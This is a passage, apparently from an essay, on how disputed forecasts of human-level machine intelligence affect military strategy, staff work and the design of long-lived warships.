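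The disagreement over dates matters more for strategy and command, because they draw on many abilities at once. The definition of human-level intelligence matters too, since a machine could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's standard and still fail at a tenth of a staff officer's tasks, which might include judging when an enemy is ready to negotiate.

The exact year in which machines reach human-level intelligence matters less in practice because weapons stay in service so long. A warship that enters service in 2030 and stays for 30 years will still be at sea in 2040, 2047 and 2050. If Kokotajlo is right, machines will reach that level before the ship enters service. The ship's designers can leave room for new computers and software without deciding whether Erdil, the superforecasters or the experts are right.
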